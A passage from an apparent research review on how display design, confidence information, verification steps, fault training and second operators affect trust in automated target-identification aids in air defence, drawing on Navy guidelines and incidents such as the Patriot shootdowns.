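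In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) went on to put the reliability information on the display. They compared a pie chart with a random mesh pattern, each either combined with the target's identity or shown separately. The combined displays seem to have worked better, plausibly because a busy operator may never look at a separate gauge.

Both experiments support telling users how reliable an aid is. This helps users set their threshold for firing, but it doesn't make friends and enemies look any more different, so a lower reliability figure for "unknown" should lead to fewer friendly deaths and more missed enemies. The right figure also depends on the mix of targets, as it did for the "missile" labels earlier.

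*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* came closer to combat conditions. Twelve military police soldiers fired real rifles in time-stressed scenarios, wearing goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees. Their identification aid was 100 or 60 per cent reliable, and both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected the results. This supports the idea that an aid's reliability matters under time pressure, but the study didn't test the effect of telling soldiers how reliable the aid was.

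### Showing confidence for each label

A system can also show its confidence in each label, which is useful if the figure changes with the evidence. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people a target-detection task with an imperfect aid. They described the aid as an expert or a novice, and it showed confidence of 75, 50 or 25 per cent. Participants were more willing to follow the aid when it was described as an expert and showed high confidence.

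Showing operators the machine's confidence helps only if that confidence is well calibrated. Showing the confidence of the Air Force recogniser described earlier would probably have made its users' decisions worse.

People may also combine the machine's figure with their own opinion too simply. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, a 2024 study, found that people tended to average the two. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a track is hostile and the machine shows 90. The average is 55 per cent regardless of the machine's record, but the operator should move much closer to 90 if that record is excellent and might ignore the machine if it is terrible.

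### Display guidelines from the US Navy

The Navy's threat-assessment research led to seven display guidelines, which Liebhaber and Feher based partly on experiments and partly on what air-defence officers said they wanted.

| Guideline | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Open a threat window beside a track when the operator selects it | Officers' preferences |
| Show the threat rating as a graphic, with the words high, medium or low | Officers' preferences, and studies of how people read probabilities |
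| Show how the rating has changed over time | Officers' requests, and a theory of how people explain evidence |
| List every cue used in the rating, with its measured value | Officers' preferences |
| Put the most important cues first | Experiments with Navy personnel |
| Use bars to show how far each cue raises or lowers the rating | Officers' preferences, and findings about reliance on a few cues |
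| Keep a separate list of tracks in order of threat | Officers' views and existing handwritten lists |

The officers disliked numbers because a figure such as "5.3" suggests more precision than a judgement of threat has. That is a fair point, but with only three words for the rating, operators can miss a real change within one category. The proposed window partly solves this by plotting the rating's history on a seven-level scale.

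The bars are probably the most useful feature, because they show which cue has raised a rating, such as the returning fighter's missing IFF reply in the earlier example. The window also lists a track's previous numbers, which might have helped on the Vincennes. But the guidelines do not cover whether the ship's own sensors are working. On the Gettysburg, a broken IFF system could still have produced a bar that made a friendly jet look more dangerous.

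The advice to put familiar cues first may work against the rest. It suits the way officers already think, but those officers tended to stick to their first guess about an aircraft. Based on interviews, other researchers had suggested in 1992 that displays should let the operator compare alternative explanations and should show how common an event is. These suggestions address the tendency more directly, but neither is among the seven guidelines. The second would also help with the problem of rare missiles.

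The Navy did test an earlier decision-support display from TADMUS, a programme it set up after the Stark and Vincennes incidents. Liebhaber and Feher describe the system as a whole as successful. A later version listed evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, but experienced personnel found its method of ranking threats too simple. The new window was meant to fix this. Its scoring method agreed reasonably well with experts' ratings, but that comparison did not test the display. Liebhaber and Feher said a usability study was still needed, so the claim that the window helps operators catch wrong labels is based on expert judgement.

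### Reasons an operator can check

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

"Matches missile profile" mostly repeats the label, while "descending at 75 metres per second, measured over four seconds" gives an operator something to doubt, because four seconds is a short time to measure over. Doubting it still takes time and knowledge.

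### Forcing a check before the shot

Making people answer before they see the machine's label can encourage independent judgement. Participants in all the experiments with aircraft and robots answered first, but many still changed correct answers after seeing the label. Writing down a first answer is therefore not enough if the person can't verify it.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators pause to think before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They point to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals, where an extra minute does not put lives at risk as it could in combat.

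In air defence, the delay while a crew checks a label can let a real missile through. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of wrong "missile" labels, but one real missile in 20 gets through while the crew is checking. In the earlier quiet-period example, where the classifier produces about ten correct and ten wrong labels, the check prevents about eight wrong shots and lets through half a missile on average. In the earlier barrage, with 99 correct labels and nine wrong ones, it prevents about seven wrong shots and lets through about five missiles. A crew might therefore use the check in quiet periods and drop it in heavy fighting, if it can tell which situation it is in.

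Some checks take no time during the attack. A crew can test its IFF on a known friendly aircraft every hour and write down the result. This could have corrected the Gettysburg operators' belief that their equipment was working, though it would not have fixed the equipment.

### Practising with faults

After the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley and the Defense Science Board both recommended training that includes surprises. Some experimental support for this comes from outside air defence. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly.

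Operators who check more can still miss errors, and the participants had more time than a Patriot crew. If half of all labels in a training exercise are wrong, soldiers may also learn to distrust a system that is nearly always right. Instructors could inject only a few faults and include attacks that the crew must stop, then score both missed faults and missed attacks.

The faults should also cover different parts of the system. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. A crew that has practised rejecting false "missile" labels may still fail to notice an attacker that the machine never flagged. The cadet study doesn't show whether training in AI helps with either problem, because the cadets differed from the public in too many ways.

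### A second crew member

The same study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that, on a simulated flight task, pairs were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong advice and to miss events that the automation had not reported. Two people looking at the same screen apparently both accept its mistakes, as the two Patriot batteries did in 2003.

Suppose two people each catch 60 per cent of wrong "hostile" labels but also reject 10 per cent of correct ones. If both must approve a shot and their judgements are independent, they catch 84 per cent of the wrong labels but reject 19 per cent of the correct ones. If the second person always copies the first, the figures stay at 60 and 10 per cent, and the second approval only adds delay.

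A second person is more likely to help if they have different information, such as a radio link to the carrier or another unit's radar picture, but the operator still has to use that information. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with advice from a machine and from what they believed was another person. The participants often disregarded both.

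The second person can also check the machine's labels without being in the room during the attack. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system. Someone doing systemic oversight could compare recorded labels with known friendly flights and find a classification rule that often wrongly labels returning jets as missiles. This would take none of the crew's time during an attack, and fixing the rule need not raise misses if real missiles still meet it. The paper is a framework from researchers in several fields, not an experiment. It also warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.
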